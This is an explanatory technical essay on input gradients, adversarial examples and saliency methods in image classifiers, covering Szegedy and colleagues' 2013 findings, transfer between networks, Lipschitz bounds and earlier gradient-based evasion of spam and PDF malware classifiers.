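# Input gradients and adversarial examples as evidence about what neural networks have learned

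## Input gradients, small perturbations and three meanings of reliance

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. In an image classifier, the input is a picture and the output is a class, such as "car" or "dog". Engineers can measure how often a trained classifier is right on new pictures, but a good score doesn't show which properties of the pictures the network uses. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a car classifier that could use either the body of the car or the highway behind it. If the two nearly always appear together, accuracy on similar pictures cannot show which one the classifier uses.

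In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that barely visible changes to an image can make an accurate classifier fail. In the same month Karen Simonyan and colleagues used derivatives of a network's output to mark the pixels that matter for a prediction. Both groups measured how the output responds to small changes in the input. Many researchers have since treated such measurements as evidence about a network's features, meaning the properties of the input that it computes and uses. Judging that interpretation requires a little calculus and some care with the word "relies", which has at least three meanings in this literature.

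### Classifiers, logits and loss

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers, x. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has three brightness numbers per pixel, so x has 120,000 entries. Each entry is called an input value, or coordinate. A feature is usually something larger, such as an edge or a patch of fur, that depends on many input values.

The network turns x into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A further function, the softmax, converts logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities:

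pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. It never changes the order of the classes, and adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is on an example, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log pₜ, where t is the true class. In the example just given, the loss is 0.14 if the true class is the first and 4.14 if it is the third.

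### The input gradient

The gradient of a function is the vector of its derivatives, one for each variable. Training uses the weight gradient, which contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights while the example stays fixed. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the input gradient, the weights stay fixed, and the derivatives are those of some output f, a logit or the loss, with respect to the input values. TensorFlow's programming tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* likewise explains that the model is no longer being trained, so its parameters remain constant and only the image varies.

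One could estimate the input gradient by changing each input value slightly in turn and running the network again. For the 200 by 200 image, that takes 120,001 runs, as Mucsányi and colleagues count. Backpropagation gets all the derivatives with one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the network and stores the intermediate values of every layer. The backward pass starts from the output and applies the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives already found for one layer by the local derivatives of the layer before. Each step gives the rate at which f changes with the value of each unit in that layer. Training uses these rates to compute the derivatives for the weights. Continuing the backward pass to the first layer's inputs gives the derivatives for the pixels.

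It matters which output one differentiates. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others (*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) has the short calculation). By the chain rule, the input gradient of the loss is therefore a weighted sum of the input gradients of the logits:

∇L = (p₁ − y₁)∇z₁ + (p₂ − y₂)∇z₂ + …

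When the network is right and very confident, all these coefficients are close to zero, so the loss gradient is tiny even if every logit responds strongly to the input. The coefficients also sum to zero, so an input change that raises all logits equally shows up in each logit gradient but cancels out of the loss gradient. A picture of the gradient can therefore look quite different depending on whether it uses the loss or a logit.

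### How far a small change can move the output

Let δ be a perturbation, the list of changes made to the input values. Several norms measure its size. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any entry, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. An L-infinity limit of 0.01 lets every pixel value change by up to 0.01. In an image with 120,000 pixel values, changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 3.5.

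Write g for the input gradient of f at x. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, give the standard approximation for small changes:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

The largest sum that a perturbation δ can produce within a budget ε depends on how its size is measured. Under an L-infinity budget, each coordinate can add at most ε|gᵢ|, which happens when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the maximum is ε‖g‖₁. Under an L2 budget, the maximum is ε‖g‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a perturbation of size ε in the direction of g reaches it. In both cases the maximum is ε times a norm of the gradient, called the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. L1 is the dual of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. More generally, the dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018)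 state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, an attack of size ε can raise the loss by up to ε times the dual norm of the loss's input gradient.

As an invented example, let f be the margin, the top logit minus the runner-up, so that the predicted class changes when f falls below zero. Suppose the margin is 4 and each of the 120,000 derivatives has size 0.005, some positive and some negative. The L1 norm of the gradient is then 600, so changing every pixel value by an estimated 4/600, or about 0.0067, would flip the answer. That is less than two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps. Random noise of the same size per pixel would typically move the margin by only about 0.012, because most of its effects cancel, whereas the coordinates of adversarial noise add up, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note.

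An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, by a search for the worst change, so that the network misclassifies it. The network's adversarial sensitivity at an input is how small that change can be and still cause a misclassification. This depends on the margin as well as the gradient, so two networks with identical gradients can have different adversarial sensitivities. Sometimes an adversarial example made for one network is also misclassified by another, which researchers call transfer.

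The derivation also connects attacks with saliency maps, which score each pixel by its supposed importance for one prediction. In the simplest version, the score is |gᵢ|, the size of the derivative. The sum of these scores multiplied by ε is the first-order estimate of the largest change that an L-infinity perturbation can cause in the same output. The map shows the sizes of the derivatives but not their signs, and the worst L-infinity perturbation depends only on the signs.

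All this holds only near x, because g is the slope at x and the slope changes as the input moves. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact as long as x and x + δ lie within one piece, but can fail once the perturbation crosses a border. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) and *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) both discuss the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, so the estimated effect of any change is zero, yet moving the input to 0 lowers the output by 1. A small gradient at the input therefore does not prove that the network is robust. A valid bound uses the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere within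 distance ε of x, which is much harder to compute than the gradient at x.

The worst-case search can also become part of training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of the worst loss within the budget small:

minimise over the weights: average over examples of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ]

At each step, the training program computes new perturbations against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. By the estimate above, for small ε this amounts to adding a penalty on the dual norm of the loss gradient. A standard model is a network produced by ordinary training, and a robust model is one trained to resist small perturbations.

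### Sensitivity, contribution and lost accuracy

Take the smallest possible case, a score with two inputs,

s = 3a + 0.1b, at a = 0.01 and b = 10.

The derivatives are 3 for a and 0.1 for b. If "the network relies on a" means local sensitivity, or how fast the output changes as the input changes, then the network relies 30 times as much on a as on b. But a contributes only 0.03 to the score of 1.03, while b contributes 1. If the phrase means contribution to this output, the network relies about 33 times as much on b as on a. Both calculations are correct, and no hidden non-linearity causes the difference.

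Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example with two investments to show that both quantities are worth knowing. Future capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go into the second, but the first produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Ancona and colleagues connect the question of where to put the next dollar with adversarial perturbations, and say people usually want an explanation to answer the question of where the final capital came from.

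The gradient ranking also depends on units. Suppose a is a length in metres, and someone records it in millimetres instead. Its value becomes 10, the formula becomes s = 0.003a + 0.1b, and b now has the larger derivative by a factor of 33. The function, the situation and the contributions (0.03 and 1) are unchanged. The ranking changes because sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output, as Mamalakis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. The problem is milder for images because the pixels of one image share a scale, but it returns when software rescales the colour channels separately. Adversarial sensitivity also depends on units, because a budget of ε in every coordinate assumes that equal steps in different coordinates are comparable.

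Contributions don't depend on the units, but they do depend on the baseline, which is the input that the actual input is compared with. The values 0.03 and 1 use a baseline of a = 0, b = 0. With a baseline of a = 0, b = 10, the contribution of b is zero. An attribution method scores each input value for its part in one prediction, and some of these methods contain a baseline that the user never chose. One common method multiplies each derivative by its input value. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that this implicitly compares the input with an all-zero one, and that if the averages have been subtracted from the data, zero represents the average state.

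A list of contributions also doesn't show how to change the output. For f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), each coordinate contributes +1 relative to zero, so the list is (1, 1). But as Hui and colleagues observe, moving the input in the direction (1, 1) leaves f unchanged. Moving it along the gradient, (1, −1), increases f.

The third meaning concerns accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines "model reliance" on a variable as the expected loss after scrambling the variable divided by the ordinary expected loss. Scrambling replaces the variable's value in each example with the value from another example drawn at random, which destroys its connection with the right answer but keeps its overall distribution. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss.

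In the two-variable case, this number depends on the data. Suppose the true quantity is s plus an unpredictable error with variance 0.1, and a and b vary independently with standard deviations of 0.01 and 5. Scrambling a then raises the mean squared error from 0.1 to about 0.102, a ratio of 1.02. Scrambling b raises it to 0.6, a ratio of 6. If b instead equals 10 in every example, scrambling it leaves the error unchanged and the ratio is 1, although b still contributes 1 to each score against a baseline of zero and the derivative with respect to b is 0.1.

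The third meaning applies to a network together with a dataset and its correct answers, whereas sensitivity and contribution are defined for a single input and don't require a correct answer. Every logit of a classifier can respond to some property of the inputs, and the classifier can still lose no accuracy when that property is removed, provided the response never raises a wrong class's logit above the correct one's.

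"Removing the information" can also mean more than one thing. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) mentions a worst-case form, which substitutes whichever value does the most damage, and a conditional form, which removes only what the other variables do not already supply. The conditional form needs examples that match on every other variable, and these are scarce when there are many variables. This is a problem for images, where pasting a patch from one photograph into another makes a picture that no camera would take. A network may fail on that picture because it is strange rather than because the original patch carried anything important.

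That worry rests on the idea of a data manifold, the small part of input space that real data lie in or near. Nearly every list of 120,000 brightness values looks like static, and photographs occupy a thin region among them. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) build their whole textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, on this picture of data as low-dimensional structure in a high-dimensional space. If this picture is right, most directions in which one can perturb a photograph lead off the manifold. The input gradient includes the network's response in all of those directions, and the training examples do little to determine what that response should be.

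## What Szegedy and colleagues found by attacking trained networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported two findings. One is about whether a single unit in a network's late layers stands for something a person could name. The other, which made the paper famous, is about tiny changes to the input. The team used three collections of images. They trained several small networks on MNIST, which contains 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, which contains labelled photographs, they used AlexNet, the convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had published in 2012. The third collection was about 10 million images from YouTube, on which Quoc Le and colleagues had trained a network with about a billion weights without labels. Szegedy's team called this network QuocNet.

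### Single units and random directions

When a network processes an image x, the units in a given layer take a list of values, φ(x). Earlier researchers had interpreted units one at a time, by finding the held-out images that gave unit i its highest values and looking for what those images had in common. In symbols, they maximised ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ over the held-out images, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, so they were maximising a random weighted sum of all the values in φ(x).

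The top images for random directions looked as coherent as the top images for single units. On MNIST, one unit responded most to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction responded most to digits with a loop at the lower left. Photographs that strongly activated a random direction in AlexNet also seemed to share a theme. The team concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

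If that is right, the images that activate a unit most are poor evidence that the unit is one of the network's features. The network might represent "loop at the lower left" as a direction spread over a hundred units. Someone examining the units one by one would miss that direction and still find a plausible label for each unit.

The evidence for the claim is thin, though, because it consists of people looking at rows of pictures. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides for a Carnegie Mellon University reading group in November 2014, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In one psychology experiment, people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. He asks how much meaning viewers would find in an equally large random set of training images.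 Without that control, we can't tell whether every direction in the network is meaningful or whether viewers would find meaning in any row of pictures.

Later researchers measured this instead of judging by eye. *Network Dissection* (2017) counts how many distinct visual concepts match some unit in a layer, then mixes the units with a random rotation and counts again. The match between units and concepts gets worse after the rotation. Because a rotation keeps all the information in the layer, the count should hardly change if single units are no better than random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) directly compares single units with combinations of units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. For most concepts, the best single unit matched the concept better than the best combination from the rotated layer. One likely reason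 is that a network applies its non-linear function to each unit separately, which makes the units special directions in the computation.

This still doesn't justify interpreting units one by one. *Network Dissection* scores a match by intersection over union, which is the area where the unit's response and the labelled concept overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even in the best network, only a small fraction of units score above 4% on any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A match also doesn't show that removing the unit would change how the network handles the concept.

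Top images also show only what activates a direction most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues remark that this leaves the network's behaviour on other inputs unexplained. Their second experiment examined inputs very close to ordinary images.

### The search for the smallest change

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on learning systems, reports that Szegedy's team began by trying to interpret how networks classify images. They wanted to know which characteristics of an image affect a network's answer, so they looked for the smallest change to the image that would change the answer. They expected the search to alter the background or the object's shape, but it produced changes that people could hardly see.

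For an image x with m input values and a chosen target class l, the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f gives the predicted class and r is the perturbation. The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value within the legal brightness range. The first condition is awkward because the predicted class stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful slope for a search to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved a penalty version:

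minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss falls as the network gives the target class more probability, and c sets how heavily distortion counts in the sum. For a given c, the team minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that computes the input gradient at a series of points and uses the most recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. The search thus uses the same derivatives as a saliency map, but at many points along a path instead of only at the original image.

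An outer line search then varies c. If c is very large, the best perturbation is zero. If c is close to zero, distortion is barely penalised, and the optimiser returns a large perturbation that makes the network assign the image to l with high confidence. The smallest successful perturbation therefore comes from the largest c that still produces the class l. Szegedy and colleagues write "minimum c", which would be correct if c multiplied the loss rather than the distortion. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes a later attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in which c does multiply the loss.

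The penalty method would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss is not convex in the input, so the search can settle in a local minimum, and the size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest possible size. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measured how loose this bound was. Their method repeatedly replaces the classifier with its linear approximation and steps to the estimated border. On four networks, the L-BFGS perturbations were about 4% to 30% longer than DeepFool's.

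Carlini's team computed the true smallest adversarial perturbations for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They used Reluplex, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Where the program finished in time, the minimum under the L-infinity norm averaged 0.038, against 0.042 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In some cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower, because the gradient search had started in the wrong direction. At least for small networks, gradient searches find perturbations that are close to the minimum size on average, but not always the smallest.

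### Results on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as a root mean square, the square root of the average squared change per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In an image of 784 pixels, multiplying the distortion by 28 gives the L2 norm, so a distortion of 0.06 has an L2 norm of about 1.7.

They attacked three linear classifiers, two networks with hidden layers of sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions), and a classifier on top of an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). The linear classifiers differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The last column gives the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%.

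| Network | Test error | Distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random noise had a much smaller effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Shalizi gives the noise level as 0.1, which must be a mistake, because noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the two sigmoid networks. By the linear estimate, random noise would need to be 28 (√784) times as large per pixel to have the same typical effect as the worst perturbation.

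The first row of the table deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, yet a distortion of 0.062 defeats it, against 0.058 for the smaller deep network. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the smallest perturbation exactly, leaving aside the limits on pixel values. Its length is the smallest, over all the wrong classes k, of

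(zₜ − zₖ) / ‖wₜ − wₖ‖₂

where t is the predicted class and wₖ is the vector of weights from the pixels to the logit zₖ. The numerator is a margin, and the denominator is the length of that margin's input gradient, which is the same at every image. So an ordinary ratio of margin to slope is enough to produce adversarial examples of this size. Depth and strange hidden features aren't needed, an observation that later researchers developed into a linear explanation of the whole phenomenon. Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed, but that classifier was also wrong on a fifth of the test images.

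### Results on photographs

The team randomly chose photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and, for each one, found a perturbation that made the network classify it as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps, so the team had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print.

Per pixel, the distortion that fooled AlexNet is about a ninth of the distortion that fooled the MNIST networks. Its L2 norm is larger, about 2.5 compared with 1.6, because AlexNet has roughly 150,000 input values. How small an attack appears therefore depends partly on the norm and the image size.

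Szegedy and colleagues did not report any test with human viewers. They called the changes "imperceptible" in the abstract in the 2014 conference record and "hardly perceptible" in the preprint. "Hardly perceptible" fits the evidence better, especially for MNIST, where the changes are larger.

For QuocNet, the team trained a classifier on the outputs of the network's last layer to separate cars from everything else, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Small perturbations made it fail to recognise randomly chosen cars. QuocNet had learned its weights without labels, so the weakness does not require features trained to predict classes. But the classifier was trained with labels, and the attack had to work through both the network and the classifier. The paper gives no distortion figure for this case.

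### Do the same images fool other networks?

A perturbation might work only because of an accident in one network's weights. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues ran the adversarial images made for each MNIST network through the others. The table below shows the error rates for four of the networks, with each network's error on undistorted training images in the first row.

| Images | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Linear, decay 1 | 100-unit layers | 200-unit layers |
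|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Made for linear, decay 0.0001 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Made for linear, decay 1 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Made for 100-unit layers | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Made for 200-unit layers | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% |

Only some of these error rates are evidence of transfer. The images made for the network with 100-unit layers clearly transfer to the linear classifier with weak decay, raising its error from 6.7% to 28.9%, while larger noise has no such effect. The same images cause 21.1% error in the linear classifier with strong decay, but this isn't transfer, because that classifier is already wrong on 21.2% of clean images.

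Images made for the linear classifier with strong decay transfer most strongly, but they also have the largest distortion, 0.14. Size alone cannot explain the result, since noise of 0.3 caused only about 5% error in the two sigmoid networks. Still, because distortion differs between rows, the rows do not give a fair comparison of the sources.

All these networks had learned from the same images, so the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one network on the second half, then attacked all three on test images. With the perturbations left at their original size, examples made for a network trained on the first half caused 5.9% error in a network of the same shape trained on the second half, while Gaussian noise of about the same size caused 2.4%. Examples made for the second-half network caused 8.2%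 error in the first-half network of the same shape, compared with 2.2% for noise.

When the team enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the two error rates rose to 43% and 27%, compared with 2.7% and 2.6% for noise of the same size. The two networks trained on the same half had different shapes, but enlarged examples made for one still caused 98% error on the other, and 96% when the roles were reversed.

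The printed formula for the enlargement is

x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x′ is the original adversarial image. Taken literally, it gives the perturbation an L2 norm of 0.1, which for 784 pixels is a root mean square of only 0.0036. That would shrink the perturbation to about a seventeenth of its size. The formula matches the reported distortion of 0.1 only if the norm in it means the root mean square. The text also describes the change from 0.06 to 0.1 as an increase of 40%, when it is about 67%.

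In the abstract, Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the same perturbation can make a network trained on a different subset of the data misclassify the same input. That is accurate, but the smallest perturbations had little effect on the second network. In the 5.9% case, they made it misclassify only about one image in thirty more than noise did, and it still classified 94% of the images correctly. The large effect came from perturbations roughly two thirds bigger than needed to fool the first network.

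We would expect this pattern if the two networks had similar but not identical borders between classes. A minimal perturbation moves an image barely across the first network's border, so a slight difference in the second network's border can leave the image on its original side. The enlarged perturbation moves the image well past the first border, so it is more likely to cross the second as well.

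The sample may also have been small. Almost all the reported transfer rates are whole multiples of 1/256 (5.9% is 15/256, and 26.2% is 67/256), which suggests that each test used 256 images. Noise would cause about six errors, so fifteen are unlikely to be due to chance, and the other pairs of networks show the same pattern. But each condition had only one network.

The tables count any wrong answer, so they don't show whether the second network makes the same mistake as the first. All the networks in these tests were small and non-convolutional. Transfer between networks trained on separate images can't depend on memorising the same pictures, but other things the networks shared could still explain it, including the source of the data, the sigmoid units and the training method.

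Szegedy's team took transfer as a sign that adversarial examples might be useful for training. They trained a network with two 100-unit layers on MNIST, mixing in a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its error on unperturbed test images was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and perturbing the higher layers helped more than perturbing the input.

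### Bounding each layer

To explain the instability, the team tried to limit how fast a network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

holds for every x and r. The input gradient gives the slope at one point, while the Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere. A network applies its layers in turn, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the bound for a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector.

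Szegedy and colleagues list bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of all eight is about 790,000, though the paper does not calculate it.

Even this product omits the effect of max pooling, which AlexNet uses between some of its convolutional layers. Max pooling slides a window over a layer's output and keeps the largest value in each window. The team argued that max pooling never expands a change. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, show that this is false when the windows overlap, because one input value can be the maximum in several windows and so appear several times in the output. For windows 3 wide that move 2 steps at a time, as in AlexNet, the correct constant is 2. AlexNet has three such pooling layers, which raises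 the product to about 6.3 million.

A large product of layer bounds does not show that adversarial examples exist. To reach it, a perturbation would have to leave each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most, with no ReLU reducing it. Real perturbations fall far short of it. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, multiplied the bounds for the convolutional layers of a trained copy of AlexNet and got about 2,510. They also calculated how strongly the network stretches very small changes around 500 ImageNet images, and the largest factor was 1.44. Between a million random pairs of images, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.0073.

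*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which puts it out of reach for large networks. The paper's upper bound for AlexNet is 36 million, "probably well above" the true value. Shalizi found the Lipschitz argument unpersuasive because the constant is a global property, while adversarial examples are local.

A small bound, by contrast, would prove something. Avant and Morgansen show that no perturbation of length ε can change the predicted class if

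εL < margin / √2

The smallest change that makes the top two logits equal lowers the larger and raises the smaller by half the margin each, and its length is margin/√2. If the logits cannot move that far, the predicted class cannot change.

For the guarantee to be useful, L must be small compared with the margin. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 would divide both L and the margin by 1,000 and leave every adversarial example in place. The guarantee is nearly useless for AlexNet. With a margin of 10 and L at 790,000, it covers only perturbations shorter than about 0.000009, while those the attack found had lengths of about 2.5. Avant and Morgansen get better guarantees by bounding L only near a given image. For one small MNIST network, this raised the guaranteed distance from about 0.0005 to 0.05.

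### Discontinuity and dense pockets

The experiments show that the logits change a great deal over distances that look negligible to people. In the abstract, the team described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent", but the logits are continuous in the strict sense, because the layer bounds in the same paper show that they have a finite Lipschitz constant. The predicted class jumps at the border between two classes, as it does in every classifier.

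Szegedy and colleagues end the paper by conjecturing that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A rational number lies between any two numbers, yet a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. In the same way, adversarial examples might be close to every test image without ever appearing in the test set, which would explain how a network can be accurate despite them.

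Taken strictly, the comparison with the rational numbers is wrong. If a network classifies x correctly with a positive margin, the Lipschitz bound guarantees a small ball around x in which the class doesn't change, so adversarial examples are not dense there. Because the logits are continuous, any adversarial example clearly across the decision boundary is surrounded by a small ball of other adversarial examples. The set of adversarial examples therefore has positive volume, while the set of rational numbers has zero volume.

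The results still support a weaker claim, that nearly every image tested has a misclassified region within a short but definite distance, and that random noise rarely reaches it. With noise of 0.06, test errors were between 2.2% and 2.6%, compared with about 2% on clean images.

The team also described the misclassified regions as "pockets", but their results are evidence against this. Each network still misclassified 100% of its own adversarial images after the perturbations were enlarged by two thirds. If the regions were small pockets, the enlarged perturbations should often have passed through them and out the far side. In a linear classifier, the region beyond a border is not a pocket, because only flat borders with other classes limit it. Random noise rarely reaches that region because few directions lead straight towards the border.

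Shalizi reports two remarks from the reading group that help to explain the apparent conflict between adversarial examples and good test accuracy. Martin Azizyan observed that errors on a dense set of inputs need not affect the average error. David Choi suggested that in very high dimensions most points may be close to some border, whatever the classifier. Shalizi himself suggested that training samples have large gaps between them, and that training for average accuracy does not constrain the function's small-scale behavior inside those gaps.

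### Earlier attacks on malware filters

Other researchers had used input gradients against classifiers before Szegedy's team did. Biggio and Roli trace research on attacking classifiers back to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen words could get an email past a linear spam filter. Earlier in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their method follows the gradient to lower the classifier's score as far as it can within a fixed distance of the original input. It looks for the most confident mistake within that distance, while Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that causes any mistake.

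In one experiment, Biggio's team attacked a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that predates deep learning. They turned an MNIST "3" into an image that the classifier took for a "7", though it only weakly resembled one. Shalizi's 2014 notes recommend that someone try adversarial examples on a support vector machine, which Biggio's team had already done.

Their main test used malicious PDF files, which the classifiers recognised by counting about 100 keywords. To keep the file working, the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear support vector machine. Since the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached a limit, then moved on to the next.

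Biggio's team also attacked classifiers whose weights they treated as unknown. They trained a substitute on 100 other files, labeled by the target classifier, and computed the attack on the substitute. It worked almost as well as a direct attack. Biggio and Roli call this the first demonstration of transfer. The networks in Szegedy's transfer tests had not learned from each other's answers, which makes their resemblance more surprising. However, Biggio's team got similar results when they trained the substitute on the true labels.

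### What an attack can establish

In the PDF experiment, neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool than support vector machines, because the networks' scores were almost flat far from the border and the gradient search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards harmless files, evasion became much more successful. A failed attack may therefore be due to a weak search rather than a robust classifier. A successful attack can be checked without trusting the search, because anyone can run the network on the original and altered inputs and compare the answers. Proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance requires a method such as Reluplex, which Carlini and colleagues could apply only to networks with a few hundred units.

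A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a ground-truth classifier to decide whether it is. This classifier represents how a person would label the input, and it must give the original and the perturbed version the same class. It must also cover inputs that never occur as natural images. Everyone still sees a car in a photograph of one with invisible noise added, but people may disagree about a "3" that has been pushed a long way towards a "7".

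Where the label is clear, the attack shows that the network's answer depends on something besides the properties people can see in the picture. If it depended only on those properties, two pictures that look the same would get the same answer, and for AlexNet they don't. The network may still use visible shapes, since the perturbation may simply outweigh them. A network that correctly classifies half of a set of digits through noise that makes them unreadable to people is evidently responding to something in the digits.

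The attack doesn't identify the "something else". It measures sensitivity in the worst direction, not contribution or lost accuracy. That direction might correspond to a faint pattern that accompanies ostriches in photographs, or it might equally be an accident of how the network treats inputs that the training images didn't constrain. Transfer between networks trained on separate images makes an accident unique to one network less likely, but networks with the same design and training method could share accidents too. Later researchers separated the two possibilities with a different experiment, using the perturbations themselves as training data.

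## How derivatives are turned into explanations

An explanation method scores each input value for its part in the answer a classifier has given, using the same derivatives that an attack uses to find an input change that alters the answer. One such method predates the paper by Szegedy's team by four years, and its main test was on molecules rather than pictures.

### The gradient of a probability

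Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted to explain single predictions, at a time when most methods ranked input values by their usefulness over a whole dataset. For a classifier with two classes, their explanation vector at an input x₀ is the gradient of p(x), the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀

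A positive entry means that a small increase in that input value would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the rate. The vector doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so it can also explain a mistake.

The team trained a Gaussian process classifier, a model that outputs probabilities, to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. They described each of 6,512 compounds by how often it contains each of 142 molecular substructures, trained the model on 2,000 compounds and computed explanation vectors for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew of ten substructures that tend to make a compound mutagenic and five that counteract them. When the team ranked all 142 substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten harmful ones came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The tenth, at rank 81, hardly occurs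 in the data.

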